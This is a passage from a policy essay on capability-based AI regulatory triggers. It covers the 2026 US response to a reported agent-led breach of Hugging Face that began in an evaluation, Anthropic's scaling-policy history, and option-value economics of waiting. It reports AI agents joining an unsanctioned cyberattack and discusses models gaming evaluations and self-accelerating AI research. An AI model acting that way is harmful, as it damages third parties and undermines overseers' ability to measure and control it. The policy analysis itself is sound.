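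Waiting for validation would not remove the incentive to game the tests. Researchers can show today that a test's scores track real ability in models whose developers mostly want high scores, but that finding might no longer hold once a high score can stop a release. An advocate of waiting could answer that researchers should first identify which tests are harder to manipulate. That is reasonable, but it would justify a delay only for studies in which evaluators try to manipulate the scores, not for ordinary validation, which assumes that nobody is trying to manipulate them.

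### Whether evidence will arrive in time

The three arguments so far concern the harm that a bad trigger would do. A legislator could accept them all and still refuse to wait, because the danger might arrive before the law. Dean Ball answered this worry during the debate over SB 1047, in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*. He said that someone who thinks waiting is too risky has to believe all of the following:

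1. Models will leap from causing hardly any harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
2. Those models will be uncontrolled, for instance because a developer publishes the weights or supervises its own system badly.
3. Policymakers will remain indifferent while this happens, over perhaps 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the first belief the most plausible because the damage from a cyberattack depends more on the target's value than on the attacker's skill, so a small gain in ability could matter a great deal. He doubted the second because developers that keep their weights private can monitor how customers use a model and cut them off. He rejected the third, pointing out that American governments had taken extraordinary powers within weeks during the pandemic, and that the federal government could seize a laboratory's computers under the Defense Production Act if it felt threatened. He expected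 a more suitable legislature to produce a better bill than SB 1047 once evidence of danger appeared.

The third belief is too strong. Alarmed officials can still fail to agree on a rule, write one that does not fit the danger, or oppose rules that others propose. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the state's frontier AI bill, which was mainly about safety plans and incident reports. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. To think waiting is risky, one only has to believe that a suitable rule may come too late, for whatever reason.

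Leicht shares much of Ball's caution about early rules but is less confident about timing. He accepts that new methods can raise capability abruptly, and that regulators who wait for effects on jobs, growth or safety may learn of the change too late. This is partly why he opposed a moratorium on state AI laws.

### The American response in 2026

Strong evidence emerged in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began in an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 1 September OpenAI placed another model, GPT-6 Astra, at the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework (*Path to Astra*).

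Ball was right that warning signs could appear before a catastrophe, but the breach counts against his confidence that private developers can control their systems. He had imagined malicious customers whom a developer could detect and shut out, whereas in this case the developer was itself testing an unreleased model.

Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system after a covered incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. However, a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, and the law would apply only to systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face breach that preceded the bill began inside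 a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill as drafted might not cover it. The bill was still in committee in late November.

Other legislation also moved slowly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. The same week, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block releases. By early December, lawmakers still had no clear consensus on what a final law should include or whether it should override state rules, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*.

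The executive branch did more, some of it before the breach. In June, besides issuing the export-control order, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. By mid-July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Conner (2026) described a federal framework in October as a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Hashim and colleagues wrote in December that a bill requiring approval before every release would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing.

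Developers may therefore already face something close to a binding trigger, with an indicator and threshold that the public cannot inspect. The voluntary September accord is at least public, and its signatories have committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA. The Commerce Department issued a binding rule on 16 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rule concerned Chinese developers who rented restricted chips through overseas data centers. It did not depend on any model's capabilities.

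In early December, no published federal rule required a safeguard or a halt when a model reached a measured capability. But it would be premature to say that waiting has failed. Only about five months had passed since the disclosure, less than the shortest period Ball allowed. A new Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses meets in January, and law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes bipartisan interest in several areas, though the timing of any law is uncertain with a Republican president.

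Even if the SAFE AI Act passed in January, most of it would take effect about 24 months after the breach, the delay Transformer warned of. The government could use the bill's emergency powers in the meantime, but it would be doing so without settled standards.

The events of 2026 also expose a tension between two of the arguments for waiting. OpenAI classified Astra under its own framework, using the kind of evaluation that, according to the argument from misfires, legislators should distrust. If that finding was good enough to justify legislation, then unvalidated tests can sometimes support a binding response. Otherwise, legislators still lacked evidence of the required quality and could reasonably ask what would count. The breach is a different kind of evidence because it was an actual event and needed no test to interpret it, but waiting for incidents means accepting some of the harm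 first.

### How long validation takes

Waiting makes sense only if someone produces a validated metric soon enough to apply to the models then in use. METR's enlarged task suite and SWE-bench Pro each lasted only months. Leading models change about as fast. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 in late June and began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September.

Validation against real outcomes is slower. The novice laboratory trial took eight weeks of lab work and about six more months to reach publication. At OpenAI's recent pace, a company could replace its leading model about three times in that time. A trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success would also need roughly four to five times as many participants, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions.

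A new model makes old results out of date, but the method that produced them may still be valid. Researchers could run laboratory trials on several models at once and check whether a quick test predicts how much each model helps people. If it does, evaluators could use it on later models within days. Regulators would then have a quick measure with a known error, which is what advocates of waiting want.

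That error would be known only for the models in the study. A trigger has to apply to the next model, which may be stronger than any of them or may have learned to recognize the test. Evaluators can reasonably extend a result to a slightly stronger model, but less so to a much stronger one. Further waiting does not close this gap, because each round of validation has to use models that already exist, so no study can give legislators a measure validated in advance for the model the trigger will cover.

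Waiting for validated metrics also requires someone to develop them. In his veto message, Newsom pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute, which was developing guidance on national security risks. Its successor has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the successor has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Private evaluators and foreign institutes continue to work on measurement, so progress does not depend entirely on this office. But an American lawmaker who wants to wait for better measurement should check whether the government is funding it.

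Bommasani and several of his co-authors have since put more weight on this problem. Their 2025 article in *Science*, described in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), is about how policy can produce evidence faster. They suggest that companies disclose more about how they reduce risks, that governments encourage outside testing before release with published results, and that the law protect researchers who test models for safety in good faith. Bommasani also observed that people have used the demand for evidence to obstruct regulation in other fields, though whether anyone is doing so with AI is a separate question. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, likewise recommends "evidence-generating policy", because AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation.

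This position is more defensible than simply waiting, and it is closer to early adoption than it first appears. It calls for some rules now, mainly on disclosure and testing. The 2024 paper also proposed a blueprint that would match conditions, including specific model capabilities, to policy responses. Someone who followed that advice would draft the triggers immediately and delay only the decision to make them binding. That delay also preserves the option of choosing a better rule later, which has some value if the interim is not too dangerous.

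### Europe's postponement

The European Union has delayed one part of its AI Act. The Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants or that manufacturers build into medical devices. Many of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force six days before that date and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as National Law Review reported in July.

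A central reason was that the harmonised standards were late. Companies were supposed to rely on these technical documents, which set out how to meet the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's proposal of November 2025, the duties would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than the two dates. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser note that commentators also saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the decision to revise the Act.

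The postponement is weak evidence about capability triggers. A system counts as high-risk because of what people use it for, not because of its score on a test of dangerous capability. The missing standards would tell companies how to comply, whereas without a capability metric a regulator cannot say when a duty applies. The EU also did not suspend the whole Act over unfinished measurement. The Commission gained its power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026, days after the high-risk delay took effect.

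The episode is some evidence that statutes are hard to correct. European legislators took about eight months to change a date, even though the Commission, many companies and a foreign government all wanted the change. Revising a disputed capability threshold could take longer, and in eight months a developer may release several new models. But the EU set an end date for its delay, which American proposals to wait for validated metrics rarely do. Without an end date, nobody can tell whether the wait has gone on too long.

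## What is learned only by operating a trigger

Advocates of early adoption argue that legislators may be unable to get a validated metric without first putting a rule into force. They claim that some faults in an indicator appear only when something depends on the result, and that nobody pays to fix them until then.

The claim that people learn by operating a trigger is stronger than the observation that tests improve with use. Researchers who run a test every month learn from it even if no rule depends on the result. The claim is that tying a rule to the test improves the indicator more than use alone would. Better safeguards are worth having for their own sake, but they don't help a regulator decide when to require them.

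### How a live rule could improve its indicator

A trigger in force creates demand for better tests. A developer that tests a model out of curiosity can accept a rough result. If the result determines whether it may release the model, the developer has a reason to pay for a more precise test, and so does anyone who suspects the result is wrong. This demand does not guarantee accuracy, because the developer may also pay for whichever test gives the result it wants.

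Borderline cases can improve the definition of the threshold. Drafters usually write with a typical dangerous model in mind. When a model comes close to the threshold in some unexpected way, someone has to decide what the definition means, and the next draft can include that decision.

A rule also leaves a record of errors, but an incomplete one. In the earlier example of 40 models a year, two of them dangerous, the regulator would on average miss one dangerous model every five years, and might not notice the miss unless the model did visible harm. Over the same five years the test would produce about 38 false alarms, and once safeguards were in place, nobody would find out whether those models would have done harm without them. The record would show procedural errors, such as late tests or weak elicitation, much more reliably.

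Finally, operating a trigger gives people experience in running the tests, interpreting the policy and settling disputes about it. If the rule is voluntary, most of these people work for the developer. A regulator gets experienced staff of its own only if it has a rule to administer.

### Anthropic's first year with a trigger

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, provides the longest record in AI of operating a trigger. Until 2026 the policy paired capability thresholds with AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were increasingly strict sets of safeguards. Anthropic (2026) says it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in some detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in when it knew more. Because the policy is voluntary, it shows only what a developer learns from a rule it is free to rewrite.

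The company reviewed its first year in October 2024. The update log kept by Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses:

- Evaluators finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- They replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others that they considered better.
- Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
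- In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required, a sixfold buffer in scale. The evaluators had no technique that could predict such a buffer with confidence.

The three-month testing deadline is a good example of learning by operating a trigger. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the deadline forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods, even though testing that often looks cautious on paper. The buffer is a weaker example, since the drafters could have asked evaluators in 2023 whether they knew how to measure it.

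Version 2.0 of the policy, released the same month, extended the interval to six months and replaced the buffer with informal estimates. It also stopped naming tests in advance, because Anthropic's most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. Instead, the company had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold. These were sensible changes to a rule that had been too specific. Most of them also made the policy easier to comply with, so an outsider reading the text would have had trouble telling whether the company made them because it had learned something or just because the rule was inconvenient.

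### Better safeguards and the grey zone

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it could no longer show that the biological risk from Claude Opus 4 was low, although it had not shown that the risk was high. OpenAI has also classified some of its models as a precaution. Also in May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people bypassing a model's restrictions, and that theft by an employee would add little.

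The ASL-3 deployment rules are mostly about people with modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons. To comply, Anthropic developed classifiers, machine learning models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic credits the policy for this work and reports that the safeguards were feasible at a reasonable cost.

Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, said that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy pushed them to make models resistant to jailbreaks. Much of the remaining work was coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the live service and keep their running costs low, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners that offered the models on their own platforms had to follow the same rules. He thought Anthropic would not have reached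 the same level of protection without something like the policy, but was unsure whether the result justified all the effort. He was less satisfied with the security work, where he worried that a few prominent measures for protecting model weights had drawn attention away from ordinary security.

These accounts come from the company and one of its officials, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have built without the policy. Some other developers introduced similar classifiers, perhaps because they were following Anthropic's example, or perhaps for reasons that would have led Anthropic to build them anyway. Still, Karnofsky offers a specific and plausible explanation, which is that a stated requirement gave busy departments a common priority they would probably not have agreed on otherwise.

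Measurement improved much less. In February 2026, nine months after the activation, Anthropic wrote that biological risk was still in a "zone of ambiguity", the grey zone where tests can no longer show that risk is low but do not show that it is high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, as the argument about demand predicts. Its results were also ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

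The grey zone also frustrated one of the policy's wider purposes. Anthropic had hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to require the same safeguards. But Anthropic was uncertain whether its models had crossed one, so it could make only a weak case to others.

The uncertainty did not matter much for the ASL-3 safeguards, because Anthropic could bear the burden of applying them without settling the question. It matters more when the response is a halt, because a developer that stops work over an ambiguous result gives up a great deal and cannot prove that stopping was necessary.

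### Higher thresholds and the pressure on evaluators

The levels above ASL-3 would probably have required a halt. Their safeguards were never fully defined, but were generally understood to include protecting model weights from theft by governments. Anthropic cites a RAND report that called the highest such standard "currently not possible". Karnofsky believed the company could meet such requirements in time only by pausing development, potentially for years, or by restricting its models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years.

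Karnofsky says this distorted the assessment of risk. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could do Anthropic extreme damage, with little benefit to the public while other developers carried on. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards would be ready. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure before it did.

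Anthropic appears to have been close to a difficult decision in February 2026, judging by its update log. On 10 February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross "AI R&D-4", the threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that less would depend on whether a model was found to have crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, it replaced its policy with a version that no longer contained AI R&D-4.

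Karnofsky's account is evidence of learning by operating a trigger, since a trial run without consequences could not have revealed this pressure. But it doesn't much help the case for early binding triggers. Anthropic learned that a severe response can make the indicator less reliable, at least when the developer also makes the decision. If a law gave the decision to a regulator, the developer could no longer resolve doubtful cases in its own favor, but it would still want a low score and would still run many of the tests or supply the model for them.

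### Version 3.0 and its critics

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this language and the pause it implied. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors, including keeping the ASL-3 protections, from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks from its models, including some used only internally.

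Anthropic's main justification was that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy still requires a delay in a few situations. For example, if Anthropic has a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

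In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) writing in a personal capacity, describe how they changed their minds about the new version as they studied it. Their first reaction was rather negative. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They believed a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, while a report in which Anthropic admits high risk and then justifies release would not. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic as an excuse.

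Williams and Freund became more positive partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. The policy had always contained an escape clause, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic had kept its commitment and then relied on this clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund preferred that it drop the commitment openly and publish more about its reasoning. They pointed out, though, that the company would still set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to redact.

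Critics of the change see the same history as a broken promise. They argue that a company that can rewrite a commitment when it becomes inconvenient had not committed itself to anything. Some complained that Anthropic had let people believe the pause was binding, and Williams and Freund agree that the company gave that impression and failed to correct it. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included version 3.0 in a list of the company's actions that troubled him, which Zvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded with a list of costly choices the company had made for safety, such as delaying the release of Claude Mythos.

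When states began to require safety frameworks, Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" to meet the requirement. Calvin considers it weaker than the company's main policy and objects that it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If he is right, a legal duty may lead developers to keep their most ambitious and experimental commitments out of the enforceable document, so less of what is learned would come from operating the binding rule.

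Karnofsky concluded from this experience that rigid commitments are harder to get right than he had thought. The critics concluded that only outsiders can hold a company to one. These conclusions are compatible. A law that bound all of Anthropic's competitors would largely remove its competitive reason for dropping the pause, although the law might not reach foreign developers. It would not by itself remove the grey zone or the difficulty of meeting the highest security standards.

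The softer version has produced some results. One roadmap goal, with a target date of 1 January 2027, was to build an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty program combined. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reported completing the goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers over the previous months. Anthropic judged its own success, but it did compare its safeguard tests with an outside standard, with no threat of a halt.

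### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has had more trouble defining one threshold than any other. It concerns AI systems that speed up the development of AI, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. The changelog in version 3.4 and the company's update log record the following changes:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development |
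| March 2025 | Split it into two, for automating entry-level research and for dramatically accelerating progress |
| February 2026 | Replaced both with one, for compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into a single year |
| April 2026 | Clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers |
| July 2026 | Excluded cases in which AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes |

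In the July version, a developer can cross the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost. The other is to double its rate of progress, compared with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models. For this second route, it must also be plausible that automated research is a large part of the reason. For example, if a developer normally triples both its training compute and the efficiency with which it uses that compute each year, its effective scale grows ninefold a year. Doubling that rate would fit two years of growth into one, increasing effective scale 9² = 81 times.

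Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Readers prompted the April clarification after the company published version 3.0, and discussion also led to the July change. Publishing a rule that people expected to matter seems to have led to the scrutiny that exposed the problems behind both changes. A careful drafter might have noticed these problems in advance, without a model near the threshold, but the second went unnoticed in two earlier drafts.

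The choice of wording mattered a lot later in the year. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But the company's models had improved at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic had meant researchers' productivity, it would apparently have been far past the threshold, though such self-reports are weak evidence. Under the wording it chose, the threshold of 2 was well inside the interval.

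These figures come from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. Anthropic had said in its August risk report that its models were below the threshold. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had been passed. An outsider could not have checked this from public models. Zvi notes that the estimated speed-up was about 1.7 before the newest internal models were included.

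On 10 November, five days after the review appeared, Anthropic told the American securities regulator that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes its explanation that the decision rested on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". On 9 November, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it admitted it was uncertain. Both findings can be correct, because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration. But the indicator is now partly a forecast, which is harder to audit than a test score.

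Karnofsky had predicted that a company would find it easier to be honest about risk once it removed the severe penalties for honesty. Anthropic's declaration fits that prediction. Under version 3.0 and its successors, crossing the threshold leads mainly to security projects, closer monitoring and outside review, and the company declared the threshold crossed less than nine months after the change. But other factors could also explain the declaration. The models had become much more capable, METR was about to contradict the company's August position or had just done so, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, when a misleading statement to investors can be costly.

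In this dispute, a borderline case improved the evidence, but only because Anthropic had invited METR in. The company's policy requires outside review only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold and then redacts much of the report, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also approves the choice of reviewers, asks for a review. A company that wrongly placed its models below the threshold could therefore avoid the review that would correct the mistake, unless the trust asked for one.

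METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this number, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster.

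A binding rule could help by giving a regulator the right to see the same evidence without publishing it. If the rule covered every large developer, the results would be comparable. Anthropic has tried to encourage comparisons with an index of how much of its AI research is done by AI. The share that its models lead, under human supervision, rose from below 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the industry has no standard method for such measurements. The index also measures who does the work, not how quickly capabilities improve.

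On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It had dropped its commitment to pause nine months earlier. But most of the acceleration came from models it had never released, and a pause on releases does not stop the company from using them for research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a halt to development infeasible and undesirable, but he wants legislation to include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", which means AI systems that develop their own successors without human help. To enforce such a limit, a regulator would probably need some version of the measurement that Anthropic has struggled to define.

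### Two air-pollution rules

American air-pollution law has a much longer record of binding rules based on imperfect measures. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for common pollutants. Its first particle limit, in 1971, applied to the total mass of particles suspended in the air, including coarse dust that mostly never reaches the lungs. In 1987 the agency replaced this with a limit on PM10, particles up to about 10 micrometers across. In 1997 it added a limit on PM2.5, the fine particles that penetrate deepest. A binding limit on particles remained in force throughout.

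Having the rule in force contributed to this improvement. It required a network of monitors, and from 1977 the law required the agency to review its limits every five years, so officials had to keep asking whether they were measuring the right thing. But much of the answer came from independent research. Harvard's Six Cities study, which linked fine particles to higher death rates in 1993, used monitoring its researchers set up themselves. Without a limit in force, a government that funded such research might have learned the same thing, but it would have had less reason to fund it, and people would have been unprotected in the meantime.

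Congress took a different approach to hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and asbestos, and for twenty years it worked badly. The 1970 law required the EPA to list each dangerous substance and then set a standard that protected health with an ample margin of safety. For substances that might cause cancer at any dose, this seemed to mean zero emissions, which could have closed whole industries. The agency was reluctant to list anything, and by 1990 it had regulated only seven pollutants.

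In that year Congress listed 189 pollutants itself and changed the order of the EPA's work. The agency first had to require each industry to match what its best-controlled plants already achieved, which for existing plants in most industries meant at least the average performance of the best 12 percent. Within eight years of setting a standard, it had to examine the remaining risk and tighten the standard if necessary. The EPA missed many of its deadlines, but it regulated far more pollution than it had under the earlier test.

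The particle limits support the case for adopting a trigger early and correcting it. The history of hazardous pollutants shows that a trigger can be binding for two decades and teach people very little, because the response it requires is so drastic that officials avoid using it. This resembles Karnofsky's account of the higher thresholds at Anthropic. The 1990 solution is somewhat like the ASL-3 safeguards, which developers could adopt without first proving how large the risk was. But the 1990 solution depended on having good controls to copy, and no AI developer has shown that it can protect its models from a determined government.

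The EPA also had advantages that an AI regulator lacks. The particles it measured in 1971 were much the same as those it measured in 1997, so evidence gathered over decades remained useful, whereas the laboratory trials of AI models were out of date by the time they finished. Measuring particles also does not change how they behave, but testing an AI model can. Above all, researchers could compare death rates in dirty and clean cities to see which measure of pollution best predicted harm. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and a trigger that works will prevent some of the events that would show where its threshold should be.

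## Comparing the cost of waiting with the cost of acting on a poor measure

Waiting for better tests and acting on a poor one both have drawbacks. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, mostly about land use and pollution. They found that the prospect of learning more can justify either delay or early action, depending on which mistakes people can undo.

### What waiting is worth

A company that can build a factory now or next year holds what finance theorists call a real option. The option can be worth keeping even if building now would be profitable, because the company may learn something during the year. In *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the think tank AEI, Rinehart (2025) applied this idea to AI bills. He argued that regulators hold a similar option, and that if they rush to keep pace with a new technology, they give up the flexibility to respond once they understand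 the problem.

Suppose a permanent rule has an equal chance of being worth +10 or −6 units, and a year of research will reveal which. Passing it now is worth 2 units on average. Waiting, and passing it only if it proves to be worth +10, is worth 5 on average. Waiting is therefore better unless the year without a rule causes more than 3 units of harm. The advantage of waiting disappears if the research is uninformative, and shrinks if lawmakers can easily repeal a bad rule.

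Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes two quantities that people call "option value". Quasi-option value is what learning adds if one waits, which is 3 in this example. The option value used in investment theory is a net value, which also subtracts what one loses by waiting. If the harm from the year without a rule is 4, the quasi-option value is still 3, but waiting is a mistake.

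Rinehart argues that existing law already covers a lot of the harm that could occur in the meantime. He points to more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, as well as consumer protection and product recall powers. These do protect against fraud and defective products, but most work after a product has reached customers. For existential risks, he wrote that detection matters more than prevention. That is hard to accept when the harm is irreversible, and detection depends on the same tests that critics call immature.

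### When the harm is irreversible

The theory of option value can also support early restrictions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. If people may later learn how much the area is worth to them, they have an extra reason to preserve it for now, even if they are indifferent to risk, because restricting development keeps the option open.

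Both the cost of complying with a rule and the harm the rule is meant to prevent can be irreversible. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, makes this point about cost-benefit analysis in general, using the example of investment in fishing fleets, which have only one use. Similarly, an AI developer could not recover money spent on security to comply with a rule that proved pointless. But a legislature can repeal the rule, while nobody can recall a model's weights after they have leaked.

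Under the well-known version of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing serious and irreversible damage should not postpone cost-effective prevention just because the science is uncertain. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked when standard economic theory supports this. In their model, people consume a good that may prove toxic, and the damage depends on how much they consume over two periods. Scientists learn more about the toxicity between the periods. The model is used to examine whether people who expect this research should consume less in the first period than people who expect none.

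Two effects pull in opposite directions. Research lets people make sacrifices only where they are needed, so they are better off on average and have less reason to sacrifice now. But people will also respond more strongly to what they learn, which makes their future exposure more uncertain, and prudent people prepare for uncertainty by consuming less today. If people can fully adjust later, caution wins only when

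P ≥ 2A

Here A = −v″/v′ measures risk aversion and P = −v‴/v″ measures prudence, the tendency to save against an uncertain future, where v is the utility function. For a standard family of utility functions, the condition holds only if the coefficient of relative risk aversion is at most 1. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of this coefficient range from 0.1 to 100, so the theory doesn't settle the matter.

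Irreversible damage is a separate reason for restraint, because people who consumed less at first have more room to respond to bad news. In a numerical example with a coefficient of 0.5, the prospect of informative research cut initial consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when the damage was irreversible. With a coefficient of 2, the effects conflicted, and better research sometimes led to more consumption. The paper also cites work by Kolstad on the reverse problem, in which a society cannot quickly undo its investment in pollution control if the damage turns out to be low, which favors less control at first.

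These results do not show whether an AI statute or an AI disaster would be harder to undo, but they show that "better tests are coming" is an incomplete argument for delay. The argument is much stronger if the rule is harder to undo than the harm. Gollier and Treich add in *Precautionary principle* that people dislike risks whose odds they don't know, which may also support precaution. AI triggers address risks of this kind.

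### Three models of learning about AI

Economists have recently built models of how fast society should adopt or scale up AI while people are still learning about its harms. Their conclusions differ largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. With probability μ, the technology will eventually cause a disaster. Every sector that uses it then suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some sectors cannot switch back. If there is going to be a disaster, it arrives at rate λ, so each year without one is mildly good news. The estimate of μ falls according to

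dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In their illustration, the probability of a disaster (μ) starts at 20 percent, and a disaster that does happen takes 20 years to arrive on average (λ = 0.05). Damages range from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 percent. The best plan is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and full adoption takes about 40 years. If the technology grows by 3.8 percent a year instead of 2.6, full adoption takes almost 60 years, because faster growth makes a disaster more damaging, while a short delay gives up little compared with the long future of growth.

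In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to ban it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. But Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. They call this a simplification and ask readers to interpret the results with caution.

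Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaced that assumption. In his model there are two periods, and people discover harm only by using AI. The more they adopt in the first period, the more likely they are to find out if it is harmful. Let b be the benefit of full adoption for one period, d the damage if AI is harmful, and δ the weight given to the second period. If society can withdraw AI after discovering harm, full adoption in the first period is worth

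b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

If b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, for example, adoption without learning is worthwhile when μ is below 25 percent. With learning, that threshold rises to about 39 percent, because people can try AI and stop if it proves harmful.

If society cannot withdraw AI, the chance to learn makes optimists adopt less at first and some pessimists adopt more. With the same values, someone who puts μ at 20 percent would adopt fully if there were nothing to learn, but would start at about 69 percent adoption if there were something to learn. Someone who puts μ at 26 percent would not adopt at all if there were nothing to learn, but would start at about 47 percent in order to find out.

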